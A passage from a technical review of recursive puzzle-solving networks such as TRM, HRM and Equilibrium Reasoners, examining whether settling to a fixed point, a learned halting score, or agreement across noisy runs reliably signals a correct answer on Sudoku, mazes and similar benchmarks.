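Shi and colleagues found correct answers in unsettled runs with several kinds of motion. On one Light Up puzzle, TRM's state was cycling through three positions after 2,048 updates, and each update changed it by about 29% of its size. The answer at that point was correct. A Tapa run had a similar cycle of seven positions and a smaller residual, but its answer was wrong. They also found correct answers in a Nurikabe run with more regular motion and a Heyawake run with irregular motion. They checked each answer at the end of the recording, so earlier answers in the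 same run may have been different.

### Failure to settle as a warning

These diagnostics also provide the best reply to the case for distrust. Only 5.5% of the 4,320 surviving failures had settled, so rejecting every answer from an unsettled state would have eliminated nearly 95% of them without checking any against the rules of Sudoku.

The runs that Krishna and colleagues followed to step 512 support the same conclusion. After a puzzle was solved, the changes in the state shrank by more than a factor of ten, while the states of puzzles that stayed unsolved kept changing a lot. Of the 875 puzzles that the attention version solved at some point, 859 never lost the solution, and the other 16 had regained it by the end. On this evidence, a state that is still changing a lot is a reason to run the network for longer or to withhold the answer.

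The odds formula given earlier can show how much a settled state should raise one's confidence only if the share of correct runs that settle is also known. If half of the correct runs met the standard applied to the 239 failures, settling would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about nine (0.5 divided by 0.055), but the one-half is an invented figure. Shi and colleagues chose their example runs to show that every combination of settled or moving and right or wrong can occur, and they warn that the examples do not show how common each combination is.

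The 5.5% is not a general rate either. It comes from one trained network on one type of puzzle, after a search that removed every failure that more updates could fix. More updates can correct a run that is still moving but not one stuck at a wrong fixed point, so settled failures are probably an even smaller share of the failures at ordinary depth on Sudoku. They could be a much larger share on Pencil Puzzle Bench, where extra computation corrected so few runs, but Illouz did not separate the remaining failures into settled and moving ones. HRM has no comparable figure, because Ren and Liu illustrated their four kinds of run without counting them.

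The threshold for calling a state "settled" also matters. At the usual 16 steps, the attention version of TRM that Krishna and colleagues tested had solved 592 puzzles, but its working memory on those puzzles was typically still changing by 2.5% per step. That is ten thousand times the threshold Shi and colleagues used, so applying their threshold at ordinary depth would reject most of the correct answers too. A looser threshold would keep more of them but also admit wrong answers from states that are changing slowly but haven't settled.

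## The case that training can make convergence reliable

Ren and Liu found wrong fixed points in a network trained in one particular way. Several groups argue that the training causes such fixed points and that better training removes most of them. If they are right, settling can become good evidence that an answer is correct, but only in a network that has learned to settle on correct answers.

Ordinary training already makes convergence somewhat more reliable, as it did in the small network that Lai and colleagues studied. Krishna and colleagues found that once TRM has solved a puzzle, its update shrinks differences in the state along the direction in which the state is moving. Even a disturbance along the direction of fastest growth dies out within 16 steps in the version with attention, but it persists in the version without attention, so the same training recipe did not make the two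 versions equally stable.

### Random starts and noise

Huang and colleagues think of each puzzle as having its own landscape of attractors in the network's state space. They distinguish four kinds of landscape and illustrate them by running a network on 256 Sudoku puzzles from 512 random starting states.

| Attractors for the puzzle | Effect of more updates | Effect of more runs |
|---|---|---|
| None decodes to the correct answer | No help | No help |
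| Correct and wrong ones coexist | Helps only runs already in the correct basin | Helps most, because a new start may land in the correct basin |
| One correct attractor with a small or weak basin | Helps weakly attracted runs to settle | Helps, within limits set by the size of the basin |
| One correct attractor with a large, stable basin | Steadily improves the answer | Adds a little |

A small residual is good evidence of a correct answer in the last two rows, where nearly every settled run is correct, but poor evidence in the first two. Huang and colleagues' Equilibrium Reasoners use TRM's architecture but change the training in two ways, both meant to move puzzles towards the last row.

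The first change is a random starting state. HRM and TRM start every puzzle from the same state, so training shapes only the region around the paths that lead from it. An Equilibrium Reasoner draws each starting state from a normal distribution. Training therefore runs the same puzzle from many starts, always with the same solution as the target, and the loss penalises any start that leads to a different answer. Variety seems to matter more than a well-chosen start. When Huang and colleagues trained a small extra network to choose a start for each puzzle, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme was 84.0%, about the same as for an ordinary TRM, while random starts gave 86.0%.

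The second change adds noise at every step:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + (1 − λ)(F(zₖ; x) − zₖ) + β εₖ

Here εₖ is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step, β = 0.01 sets its size, and λ = 0.05 shortens each step by 5%. The noise can push a run out of a shallow basin before the run settles there. Because of the noise, training also preserves a correct answer only if the network returns to it after small disturbances.

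The loss still compares the decoded answer with the known solution. It does not reward a small residual or penalize settling on a wrong answer, so any link between settling and correctness is a by-product.

| Training and test-time computation | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 16 steps, one run | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Random starts, 16 steps, one run | 86.0% | 68.6% |
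| Random starts and noise, 16 steps, one run | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| The same network, 64 steps, one run | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| The same network, 64 steps, 128 runs | 99.8% | 93.0% |

The first three rows use equal amounts of computation at test time. On Sudoku, average accuracy over five trained copies rose from 84.3% to 86.2%, a small but repeatable gain. The gain on mazes is much larger, but it comes from the shrunken network described earlier, and its size depends heavily on the baseline. Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Reasoning Models*, trained their own small TRM on the same mazes and got 77.9% instead of 44.9%. At full size, TRM solves nearly all of these mazes without special training. The maze result is therefore good evidence that training can change where a poorly performing network's runs end up, but only weak evidence of how much a full-size network would gain.

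### Choosing the run with the smallest residual

To choose among 128 runs without a verifier, Huang and colleagues average each run's residual over its last three steps and return the answer from the run with the smallest average.

Huang and colleagues compared this rule, which picks the run with the smallest residual, with a majority vote among the runs on Sudoku. For the Equilibrium Reasoner, the rule matched or beat the vote for the same number of runs and reached a higher accuracy in the end. For an ordinary TRM, it could do worse than the vote because some runs settled firmly on wrong answers. Huang and colleagues accept that the rule is not universally valid and becomes reliable only after their training.

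This comparison is the paper's best evidence for the link because the runs are on the same puzzle, so its difficulty cannot explain the result. The paper also shows that accuracy rises as the average residual falls when the network gets more steps or more runs. That evidence is weaker because more computation would tend to improve both numbers even if the residual could not separate right answers from wrong ones at any given budget.

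The rule can fail on an ordinary TRM because, among settled runs, the one with the smallest residual is usually the one that settled first, whether or not its answer is correct. Close to a fixed point, each update multiplies the residual by roughly the spectral radius, which Shi and colleagues put at about 0.92 for both correct and wrong fixed points. A run that arrives ten updates earlier therefore has a residual less than half as large. For the rule to work, training has to make correct attractors draw runs in sooner or more strongly than wrong ones do.

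Even at 99.8% accuracy, about 850 of the 422,786 test puzzles get a wrong answer, each from the run that had settled best. The figure also varies between evaluations. On a sample of 2,048 test puzzles, Huang and colleagues report 97.9% with the same numbers of steps and runs, which is about 43 failures, compared with about four at 99.8%. *Energy-Based Reasoners* reports 99.2% for the released network on a sample of the same size. The sample seems somewhat harder than the full test set, but probably not by enough to explain a tenfold difference in errors.

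The method also depends on the labels. On the original Maze-Hard, random starts and noise became counterproductive, which Huang and colleagues again attribute to the mazes with several shortest paths. They regard the choice of stored path as arbitrary, which seems too strong, because *Energy-Based Reasoners* found that ordinary breadth-first search with a fixed order of directions reproduces every stored path. A network could in principle learn that order, but the networks learn it only partly, so the conflict in training remains.

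### Training on the model's own mistakes

Helbling and colleagues give a more specific account of how training creates wrong fixed points. Their model belongs to a family called flow models, which turn random noise into an answer. For training, one mixes the true solution y with noise ε:

w = (1 − t) ε + t y

The level t runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the solution. The network D takes the mixture w and the puzzle x as input and predicts a probability for every symbol in every cell. At test time, w starts as pure noise and moves towards D's predictions. This procedure alone solves 13.1% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

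The model becomes a recursive reasoner through self-conditioning, which feeds the last prediction s back in as an extra input:

s ← D(s; w, t, x)

With w and t held fixed, this is an update map whose state is a table of probabilities readable as a candidate answer. Self-conditioning raises the solve rate to 32.6%, and more passes don't raise it further.

Helbling and colleagues trace the plateau to a mismatch between training and use, known as exposure bias. In the usual training procedure, s is the result of a single pass over a mixture that contains part of the true solution. At test time, the mixture contains no true solution, and s has been through the network many times. The network hasn't learned how much to rely on such an input. If an early pass is confidently wrong, the next pass treats the mistake as evidence and becomes even more confident.

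Their measurements fit this account. As the number of passes grew, the residual shrank but the loss against the true solution rose, so the network was converging on wrong answers.

Their remedy, Fixed-Point Forcing, changes only where s comes from during training:

1. Pick a level t at random, and an earlier level between 0 and t.
2. Run the model from the earlier level to t exactly as at test time, feeding each prediction back in.
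3. Keep the last prediction as s and treat it as a constant, so that no gradient passes back through the run.
4. Mix the true solution with noise at level t as before, and train the network to predict the solution from this mixture and s.

Training now includes the kinds of mistakes the network makes, paired with the correct answer. It also includes the small errors that remain late in a run, which one-pass training rarely produces.

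With Fixed-Point Forcing, the average solve rate over three trained copies rose from 32.6% to 99.2% on Sudoku-Extreme, from 96.2% to 98.0% on Maze-Unique, and from 36.9% to 99.9% on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. The method came in a second stage that doubled the number of training steps on Sudoku, so longer training may account for part of the gain.

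Helbling and colleagues also measured how well the residual separates right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a smaller residual than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has a smaller residual than every wrong one. The AUROC was 0.50 with ordinary self-conditioning and 1.00 with Fixed-Point Forcing.

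This is the clearest measurement of the link in this literature, and the change between the two values is strong evidence that training can create it. The 1.00 is less secure than it looks, though. Helbling and colleagues tested on 1,000 puzzles, and a network that solves 99.2% of them gets about eight wrong. If the figure describes only the ends of runs, it rests on those few failures. If it includes earlier states, many of the wrong answers come from unfinished runs, which are easy to recognise. The figure also covers only Sudoku-Extreme, and Helbling and colleagues say that convergence is not a formal certificate of correctness.

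Exposure bias cannot fully explain why HRM and TRM have wrong fixed points, because both already train on their own states, with each segment starting where the last one ended. Ren and Liu attributed HRM's failures to too few nearly solved states in training. Together, the two accounts suggest that a network has to be trained often on the particular states where it gets stuck.

### Training the settling itself

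*Energy-Based Reasoners* takes a more direct route, with a loss that trains runs to settle when they are right and to keep moving when they are wrong. The network learns a single number E(z; x), called the energy, and each update moves the state downhill:

z ← z − α ∇E(z; x)

where ∇E is the gradient of the energy with respect to the state. In the tanh example earlier, the energy was equally low at the correct attractor and the wrong one. A learned energy need not have that symmetry, because training can push it lower at states that decode to correct answers.

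The extra loss turns the average relative change r over the last few updates into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp((r − δ) / κ))

It then trains p towards the same target as the halting score, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For Sudoku, δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.05, so a state that changes by 5% of its size per update scores 0.98 and one that changes by 45% scores 0.02. A state can therefore count as "settled" while it still changes by 20% at every update, though part of that change comes from noise the method adds before each one.

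Without this loss, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 98.96% to 45.32%. That drop overstates the loss's benefit, because the same quantity also determines when training moves on from a puzzle, and nothing replaced it for that purpose. When an ordinary halting score was used instead, accuracy was 92.42%, so a fairer estimate of the benefit is about 6.5 percentage points.

As intended, in the trained networks, runs that end on correct answers reach low energy and nearly stop, while wrong ones tend to keep moving. Ending each run once the gradient was small cut computation to less than a tenth with no loss of accuracy. But some runs still settle at wrong minima. Although the networks were trained explicitly to settle only on correct answers, their learned energy was a better guide to correctness than how settled a run was. When the method chose among several runs, taking the lowest-energy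 run found the correct answer more often than taking the most settled one, and almost as often as choosing with the answer key.

An early version of that signal failed on mazes. The energy is a sum of contributions from the cells, and cells on the path had negative contributions. Long detours therefore had lower energy than shortest paths, and lowering the energy led away from the correct answer. Forcing every contribution to be zero or more fixed this, but a designer who could not tell a detour from a shortest path would have had no reason to make that change. Choosing the lowest energy among five runs also helped much less here, raising the share of mazes with a valid shortest path from 94.1% to 94.8%.

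The same work also addresses the problem of several correct solutions. On puzzles that ask for eight queens on a chessboard with none attacking another, accuracy rose from 72.2% when training used one stored solution to 100% when each run was trained against the nearest valid solution. A partial list of up to two solutions per puzzle gave 90.7%, but someone still has to supply valid solutions.

### Path independence

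The idea behind random starts predates HRM. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) defines a network as path independent on an input if it ends in the same long-run behaviour from every starting state, whether that behaviour is a fixed point or a repeating cycle. For example, the rule z ← (z + 1)/2 is path independent because it approaches 1 from any starting value, while z ← z + 1 is not.

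They measure this property by swapping states between problems. The network first runs on each problem from its usual starting state, then runs on it again from the final state it reached on a different problem. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two final states. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1.

Anil and colleagues trained networks on easy problems and tested them on harder ones. In one task, the network reads a string of bits and outputs, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The network trained on 32-bit strings, and the tests included other lengths. In another task, the network trained on 9×9 mazes and was tested on larger ones. Networks with higher path independence did better on the harder problems when given more steps. Training with random starts or a random number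 of steps improved both path independence and generalization, while penalizing path independence reduced both.

When measured problem by problem, path independence also correlated strongly with accuracy on inputs harder than the training data, provided that the network performed well on its training distribution. This condition is necessary because a network that answers every Sudoku with nines is perfectly path independent but always wrong.

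Huang and colleagues report a related figure, the gap between accuracy from one start and average accuracy over 128 starts. For an ordinary TRM, the gap was 28.6 percentage points on Maze-Unique and 3.6 on Sudoku, and after their training it was 1.3 and 0.1. These gaps are probably differences in overall accuracy rather than the share of puzzles whose answer depends on the start. If the answer to nearly every Sudoku were the same from every start, 128 runs could not have raised accuracy from 93.0% to 99.8%.

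### Methods that mainly report accuracy

People often cite other work for the same view, but most of it shows that networks trained to settle are accurate, which is a different claim.

Movahedi and colleagues show that FPRM's residual rule stops it close to the point where accuracy levels off. Helbling and colleagues credit them with observing that convergence comes to predict correctness. But a rule can stop runs at the right time on average without separating the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Daulbaev and colleagues also found in their tests that FPRM's final states were still changing, so any signal in its residual comes from the state slowing down, not from it having reached a fixed point.

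*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) introduces Attractor Models, which replace the loop with a solver that searches for the fixed point directly. With 27 million parameters, they reach 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% on Maze-Hard. With 7 million, they reach only 54.3% and 46.7%, well below a TRM of that size. This is consistent with Jolicoeur-Martineau's poor results from a solver in a small network. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad measured accuracy and how often the solver converged, but not whether the converged answers were correct.

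Their language-model results show why the second measurement cannot replace the third. In one small model that predicts the next piece of a text, the solver converged for 99.7% of the pieces. Suppose that half of the model's top guesses were wrong, though a model this small probably gets more wrong. At least 99.4% of the wrong guesses would then have converged too. Convergence would therefore give almost no information about whether a guess was correct, since by the odds formula given earlier it would multiply the odds of a correct guess by at most 1.006.

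Hakimi (2026), in *Form Follows Function*, trains a network called the Recursive Stem Model with a loss on the final step only, after warm-up updates without gradients. It reaches 97.5% on Sudoku-Extreme and about 80% on Maze-Hard, and can run for about 20,000 steps. Hakimi proposes treating a run that fails to settle as a warning, but does not measure how often the warning is right, and states that convergence does not guarantee a correct answer. The result also makes it harder to tell which design choices matter. When Huang and colleagues put the loss only on the last step of a long run, their network solved 51.8% of Sudokus, and it needed a parameter update after every segment to reach 74.7%. Hakimi's network differs in other ways, including a gradual increase in the number of updates during training.

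*One Step Forward and K Steps Back* (2026) trains a network to remove noise from a solution over several recursive steps, so that training more closely resembles use. It reports higher accuracy than TRM on ARC-AGI but does not address whether settled answers are more often correct.

### From solved puzzles to new inputs

In every method where the link between convergence and correctness was measured, it came from training on problems with known solutions. How strongly this supports relying on convergence for new problems depends on how much they differ from the solved ones.

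There is good evidence for the link between settling and correctness on new puzzles of the same type and difficulty. It held on Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles for three differently trained models. Anyone with spare solved puzzles can also check it directly. If 1,000 settled answers to fresh puzzles are all correct, the error rate among settled answers is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The check must use the same selection rule as the final system, because the best-settled of 128 runs is not a typical run. The bound holds only if later puzzles come from the same source.

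The main evidence on harder problems of the same type is the correlation that Anil and colleagues found, which is encouraging but concerns path independence, not the residual. Difficulty can also change whether a training method works. Ordinary self-conditioning already solved about 99% of an easier set of Sudokus, and Helbling and colleagues saw its confident wrong fixed points only on the harder set. Testing on the easy puzzles alone would have given little reason to expect them.

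There is almost no evidence on whether reliable convergence carries over to a different type of problem. Huang and colleagues, Helbling and colleagues and *Energy-Based Reasoners* all trained a separate network for each type of puzzle and tested it on that type. Equilibrium Reasoners scored 55.3% on Mini-ARC, a small-grid relative of ARC-AGI, compared with 48.4% for TRM, but this again measures accuracy after training on solved examples.

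The link may also not carry over to new problems by itself, because the fixed points belong to the update map, which changes with the input. Shi and colleagues show that if w is a fixed point for problem x, its residual on another problem x′ is exactly ‖F(w; x′) − F(w; x)‖, the change that the new input makes to the update. If there is any change, w is not a fixed point for x′. Each new problem therefore has its own attractors, which training has shaped only indirectly, through what the network learned from other problems.

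On an unfamiliar problem, the first and last rows of the table of landscapes can look identical. When there is a single attractor with a large, stable basin, the model settles quickly and reaches the same answer from different starts, whether that answer is right or wrong.

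## The case for a learned correctness score

An alternative to relying on convergence is to train part of the network to predict whether its answer is right. TRM already does this with its Q head, which produces the halting score. Sghaier and colleagues argue that the Q head is often good enough to replace a verifier when choosing among many runs.

### Probabilistic TRM

Their method, Probabilistic TRM or PTRM, takes a trained TRM and changes only how it runs at test time.

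1. Start K runs on the same puzzle.
2. At each of D steps, add fresh Gaussian noise of size σ to the latent state of every run. One step here is as long as one supervised step in training.
3. After the last step, compute the halting score of each run.
4. Return the decoded answer of the run with the highest score.

The noise has to be added to the state. Sghaier and colleagues also tried sampling each cell's symbol from the decoder's probabilities, but with 100 samples this raised coverage on Pencil Puzzle Bench only from 81.2% to 81.5%. Adding noise to the state raised it to 96.0%. Symbols sampled cell by cell rarely form a coherent new answer. The Q head also gives all these samples the same score, because it computes the score from the state, which they share.

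Noise matters most early in a run. With 25 runs per puzzle, accuracy was 91.8% with noise at every step, 89.6% with noise only in the starting state, and 85.6% with noise only in the second half of the run. This fits the earlier evidence that the first few updates largely determine a run's outcome.

### How well the score chooses

On 100 validation puzzles from Pencil Puzzle Bench, the average halting score ended near +6 for correct runs and −6 for wrong ones, which correspond to estimated probabilities of correctness of 99.8% and 0.2%. But a few wrong runs can still score high without changing the average much, and just one can cause a wrong answer to be selected from 100 candidates. Comparing selection with coverage is therefore a harder test.

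| Task | Runs | One run, no noise | Majority vote | Highest score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil Puzzle Bench, validation set | 100 | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 100 | 87.3% | – | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| N-Queens, 10×10 | 20 | 82.4% | 80.9% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| N-Queens, 16×16 | 20 | 48.1% | 43.1% | 75.5% | 82.1% |
| Maze-Hard, stored path only | 100 | 83.8% | 87.0% | 84.5% | 95.7% |
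| Maze-Hard, any shortest path | 100 | 90.8% | 93.2% | 91.3% | 98.0% |

On only 1.4% of the puzzles in the Pencil Puzzle Bench validation set (four or five of 313), the runs included a correct answer but the score did not select it. For the vote, the figure was almost 10%. A vote selects the correct answer only if it is the most common one, but a good score can select a rare one, as it did on a puzzle where 92 of the 100 runs failed. A single run of 1,600 steps, which used the same amount of computation, solved only 83.4% of the puzzles.

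These figures may be slightly inflated, because Sghaier and colleagues used the same validation set to choose which version of the trained network to keep. On their 49 separate test puzzles, the same settings raised accuracy from 62.6% to 89.8%, and tripling the number of steps brought it to 91.2%.

On Sudoku-Extreme, about three-quarters of PTRM's remaining errors are puzzles that no run solved, so a perfect verifier would raise accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. But the learned score has no clear advantage over a vote on this benchmark. In a smaller test with 25 runs per puzzle, both methods peaked at 98.5%.

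### Puzzles with many valid answers

The score's advantage is clearest on N-Queens, where the solver completes a partly filled chessboard so that no two queens attack each other. Sghaier and colleagues trained TRM only on boards with a single valid completion, then tested it on boards that often had several.

On 16×16 boards with five queens placed, the typical puzzle had 81 valid completions. The vote returned a valid one for 3.7% of these puzzles and the score for 66.8%, with coverage at 79.2%. On boards with at least 11 queens placed, which typically had one valid completion, the vote returned a valid one for 98.6% and the score for 99.0%.

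The vote fails because successful runs produce many different completions, while unsuccessful runs often return the original board with no queens added. That unfinished board can then win the vote. The Q head scores each run separately and gives the unfinished board a score near zero, no matter how many runs return it.

### Is the score calibrated?

If the score were calibrated, answers with an estimated 90% probability of being correct would be right nine times out of ten. *Speed is Confidence* (Dillon, 2026) reports strong calibration for TRM on Sudoku-Extreme, but most of the evidence is for the weaker claim that runs whose score rises early are more often right.

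Dillon ran 12 parallel attempts at each puzzle, using three trained networks and four rotations of the grid, and returned the answer from the first run whose estimated probability of being correct passed one half. This gave 97.2% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for averaging the predictions of all 12 runs, and took about a tenth of the steps. The answer was right 99.2% of the time when a run passed that threshold at the first step, and 78% of the time when none did before the eighth.

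Dillon found that the score generally stayed below one half on puzzles the network failed, and that the network halted before the eighth step on fewer than 5% of them. Confident mistakes still matter once most other errors are gone. First-step halts, the earliest possible signal of confidence, covered 86.3% of the puzzles, and 0.8% of them were wrong. Those mistakes amount to about 0.7% of all puzzles, or roughly a quarter of the race's errors.

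The score also seems to be a better stopping signal than the residual. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* compares the two in 46 versions of TRM and HRM, most of them compressed to save memory.

In this 2026 comparison, stopping a run when the answer half of the state changed little was clearly worse than stopping on the halting score in 22 networks and about as good in 17. The comparison covers when to end a run, which is easier to decide than which of many runs to believe.

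### Where wrong answers score highly

On Maze-Hard, making 100 noisy runs instead of one run without noise raises coverage by 11.9 percentage points when only the stored path counts as correct, but choosing by score keeps only 0.7 points of that gain. Counting any shortest path as correct narrows the gap between coverage and score selection from 11.2 to 6.7 points, though the vote still does better than the score.

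The ambiguous maze labels described earlier may cause part of the trouble. N-Queens training did not have this problem because every training board had only one solution.

Another likely cause is that a wrong path can look finished. A path that is two steps too long has no visible flaw, whereas a wrong Sudoku grid usually contains a clash that keeps some cells uncertain. In *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback*, Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain TRM's decoder was about its least certain cell. On 900 test mazes, TRM gave 72 answers that were not shortest paths, and in 71 of them the decoder was highly confident about every cell. The AUROC of this confidence was 0.607 on mazes, not far above chance, and rounded to 1.000 on Sudoku. These results are for the decoder's confidence, not the halting score, but both are read from the same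 half of the state.

Heavy noise can also make the score unreliable. On 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with 25 runs each, score selection fell from 98.5% at σ = 0.3 or below to 80.0% at σ = 1.0. Coverage barely changed and the vote lost less than four points, so the runs were still producing correct answers, but selecting by score missed them more often. TRM without noise solved 88.9% of a sample of the same size, which is better than score selection at σ = 1.0. The noise probably produced states unlike any in the Q head's training. Sghaier and colleagues used σ = 1.0 on mazes and N-Queens, where it works well for finding answers, but the same setting harms score selection on Sudoku, and detecting this requires solved puzzles.

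Extra candidates never reduce accuracy when a verifier picks the answer, but they can when an imperfect score does. Suppose each wrong run has an independent 1% chance of scoring higher than every correct run. Among 100 wrong runs, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Something like this seems to happen on mazes. When Shi and colleagues picked the highest-scoring answer from 6,400 steps of a single run, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 85.1%.

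The same effect appears when PTRM stops early. When it did one noisy run at a time and stopped once the estimated probability passed 0.9, it reached 94.9% accuracy on the Pencil Puzzle Bench validation set, using an average of 76 steps instead of 1,600. Doing 50 runs at a time lowered accuracy to 92.3%, because a larger group is more likely to contain a run that passes 0.9 early with a wrong answer.

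Sghaier and colleagues also used the score to steer the search, pushing the state in the direction that raised the score. Accuracy was essentially the same as with noise alone. A score that ranks finished answers well may therefore not help find them.

Gains were small on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. The usual procedure runs the network on many transformed copies of each task and takes a vote. PTRM ran the network 25 times on each copy and kept only the highest-scoring run for the vote. The share of tasks solved on the first guess rose from 7.4% to 8.5%, but the share solved within the two guesses the benchmark officially allows stayed at 9.7%.

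### GRAM and its process reward

PTRM adds noise to a network that trained without it. Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, instead train a network, GRAM, that learns what noise to add. GRAM first computes an ordinary update u of the answer half of its state, then adds a random shift:

z_H ← u + ε, with ε drawn from N(μ(u), σ²(u))

The mean μ and spread σ of the shift both depend on the current state. During training, the shifts come from a second noise source that receives the solution as input, and the first source learns to imitate it. Only the first source is available at test time.

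One run of GRAM solved 86.6% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, and a majority vote over 20 runs solved 96.1%. One long run of TRM, using about as much computation as the 20 GRAM runs, solved 92.1%. On 10×10 N-Queens, voting raised GRAM's accuracy from 89.7% to 100%, even though many boards had several solutions. Voting failed for PTRM because too many runs agreed on the same invalid answer.

Baek and colleagues also describe a learned alternative to the vote, the Latent Process Reward Model. It is a small added layer v that reads the state at each step t and trains with the loss

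Σₜ (v(zₜ) − r)²

where r is 1 if the run's final answer is correct and 0 if not. The halting score has a different target, whether the current answer is correct. Take a run that holds a wrong answer at step 5 and finds the solution at step 12. At step 5 the target is 0 for the halting score and 1 for the process reward, which has to predict that the run will recover.

This could make the process reward useful for abandoning hopeless runs early. Baek and colleagues propose it only for choosing among finished runs, where the two targets are the same, so it should have little advantage over a halting score. Its training may also be a weakness, because GRAM's training runs get their noise from the source that is given the solution. The layer therefore presumably learns from runs that succeed more often than those it will score at test time.

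Baek and colleagues used the vote in all their experiments. When Shi and colleagues trained GRAM on six tasks, the process reward and the vote came within one percentage point of each other on every task.

### A verifier distilled from labels

The halting score is in effect an approximate verifier learned from labels. The main objection to relying on it is that it should work only where a network can easily learn to check answers. The results mostly fit this objection. The score does well on Sudoku and N-Queens, where most errors show up as a clash between a few cells, and badly on mazes, where checking a path means comparing it with routes the answer doesn't show. Sghaier and colleagues suspect that performance on ARC-AGI-2 improves little because its answers are hard to verify.

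Nurikabe and Heyawake are exceptions to this pattern. Both require whole regions to be connected, which no local check can verify, and the score lost very few correct answers on the validation set that includes them. But those grids were only 10×10, and TRM already solved more than 90% of both types on its own.

Defenders of the score can reply that it needs no labels when it is used. It also needs no extra ones in training, since the solutions that teach the network to solve puzzles teach the Q head to judge them. Nor does it simply recognise answers it has seen. Sghaier and colleagues built their 16×16 N-Queens test from solutions that they had kept out of training, and the score still picked a valid completion for 75.5% of the boards, out of the 82.1% where a run had found one. (The 10×10 test is weaker evidence, because 99.5% of its completions had appeared as training targets.)

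This reply doesn't address the objection, which is about where the score is useful rather than the resources it requires. On Sudoku and N-Queens, where the score is most reliable, a few lines of code could check the answer exactly. A learned score would be most valuable in a field with many solved cases and no checker. ARC-AGI-2 comes closest to that in these experiments, and the score helped least there.

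The score can also miss the same errors as the solver, because TRM's Q head reads the same state that produces the answer. If the network has missed a shorter route through a maze, that state may contain no sign of the mistake. More runs on the same input help only if at least one of them finds the shorter route and the score then ranks that run's answer first.

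## The case for agreement across restarts and restated problems

Another way to choose an answer without a verifier is to solve the same problem several times, by restarting the model or restating the problem, and trust the answer the attempts agree on. A puzzle with one solution has many possible wrong answers, so independent mistakes should rarely match. This argument depends on the attempts making independent errors, and most research on this approach is about how to achieve that.

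### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose that each run is right with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number n of runs, the chance that more than half are right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With p = 0.6, a majority is right 64.8% of the time for three runs, 75.3% for 11 and about 98% for 101. With p = 0.4, the same numbers of runs give 35.2%, 24.7% and 2%. Voting therefore amplifies whichever tendency the runs already have. Condorcet proved this result for juries in 1785.

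The correct answer can also win with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. Write wᵢ for the probability that a run gives the i-th wrong answer. When two independent runs agree,

odds that the shared answer is correct = p² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose each run has a probability p = 0.3 of being correct, so two independent runs are both correct with probability 0.09. If the other 70% is spread evenly over 70 wrong answers, two runs agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.007, and a shared answer is correct 93% of the time. If all the wrong runs give the same answer, that probability rises to 0.49, and a shared answer is correct only 16% of the time. Two runs will almost never produce the same wrong Sudoku grid by chance, so when they do, something led both of them there, such as a wrong attractor with a large basin.

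### When runs share their errors

The usual way to measure shared error is the correlation ρ between the outcomes of two runs, averaged over problems. Each outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with variance σ². The share of correct runs among n then has variance

(σ²/n) (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is the variance for n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of language models on competition mathematics, works out an example: at ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.3 even a million attempts are worth fewer than four.

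This correlation arises even when every run gets its own random noise, because some puzzles are harder for the network than others. For example, two networks might each solve 80% of puzzles in a single run. The first has an 80% chance on every puzzle, so a vote over 100 runs solves nearly all of them. The second always solves the same 800 puzzles out of 1,000 and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 200, so voting leaves it at 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that circumstances shared by all runs push each run's chance of success below one half.

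TRM failed one Pencil Puzzle Bench puzzle in its ordinary run without noise, so Sghaier and colleagues ran the network on it 100 times with noise. In 92 runs the state stayed in the same bad region, and in the other eight it escaped and the network produced the correct answer. None of the first five runs escaped, and only one of the first 25 did.

If each run has an 8% chance of success, at least one of 100 runs will almost certainly succeed, but a vote can do worse than a single run. If the failed runs all give the same answer, a majority of five is right only about 0.5% of the time. The 92 failures may not all have decoded to the same grid, but nine identical ones would be enough to outvote the eight correct runs. More runs on the same puzzle would then make the vote more likely to return the wrong answer.

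Repeated sampling from a language model has the same weakness. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) had models judge claims and proposed solutions several times each. The median correlation between repeated samples from one model was 1.00, and a vote of three reduced the average loss by only 0.001. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defines the shared-error floor as the probability that every member of a panel gives the same wrong answer. Checking for agreement cannot reveal these errors, because the panel is unanimous.

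Agreement can still help identify doubtful answers when it doesn't improve accuracy. *LLMs as a Jury* found that repeated samples from one model could be less accurate than a panel of different models, but their agreement could better predict whether the chosen answer was right. A user who must always answer would therefore prefer the mixed panel, but might prefer repeated samples from one model if free to withhold doubtful answers.

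### Ways to make runs differ

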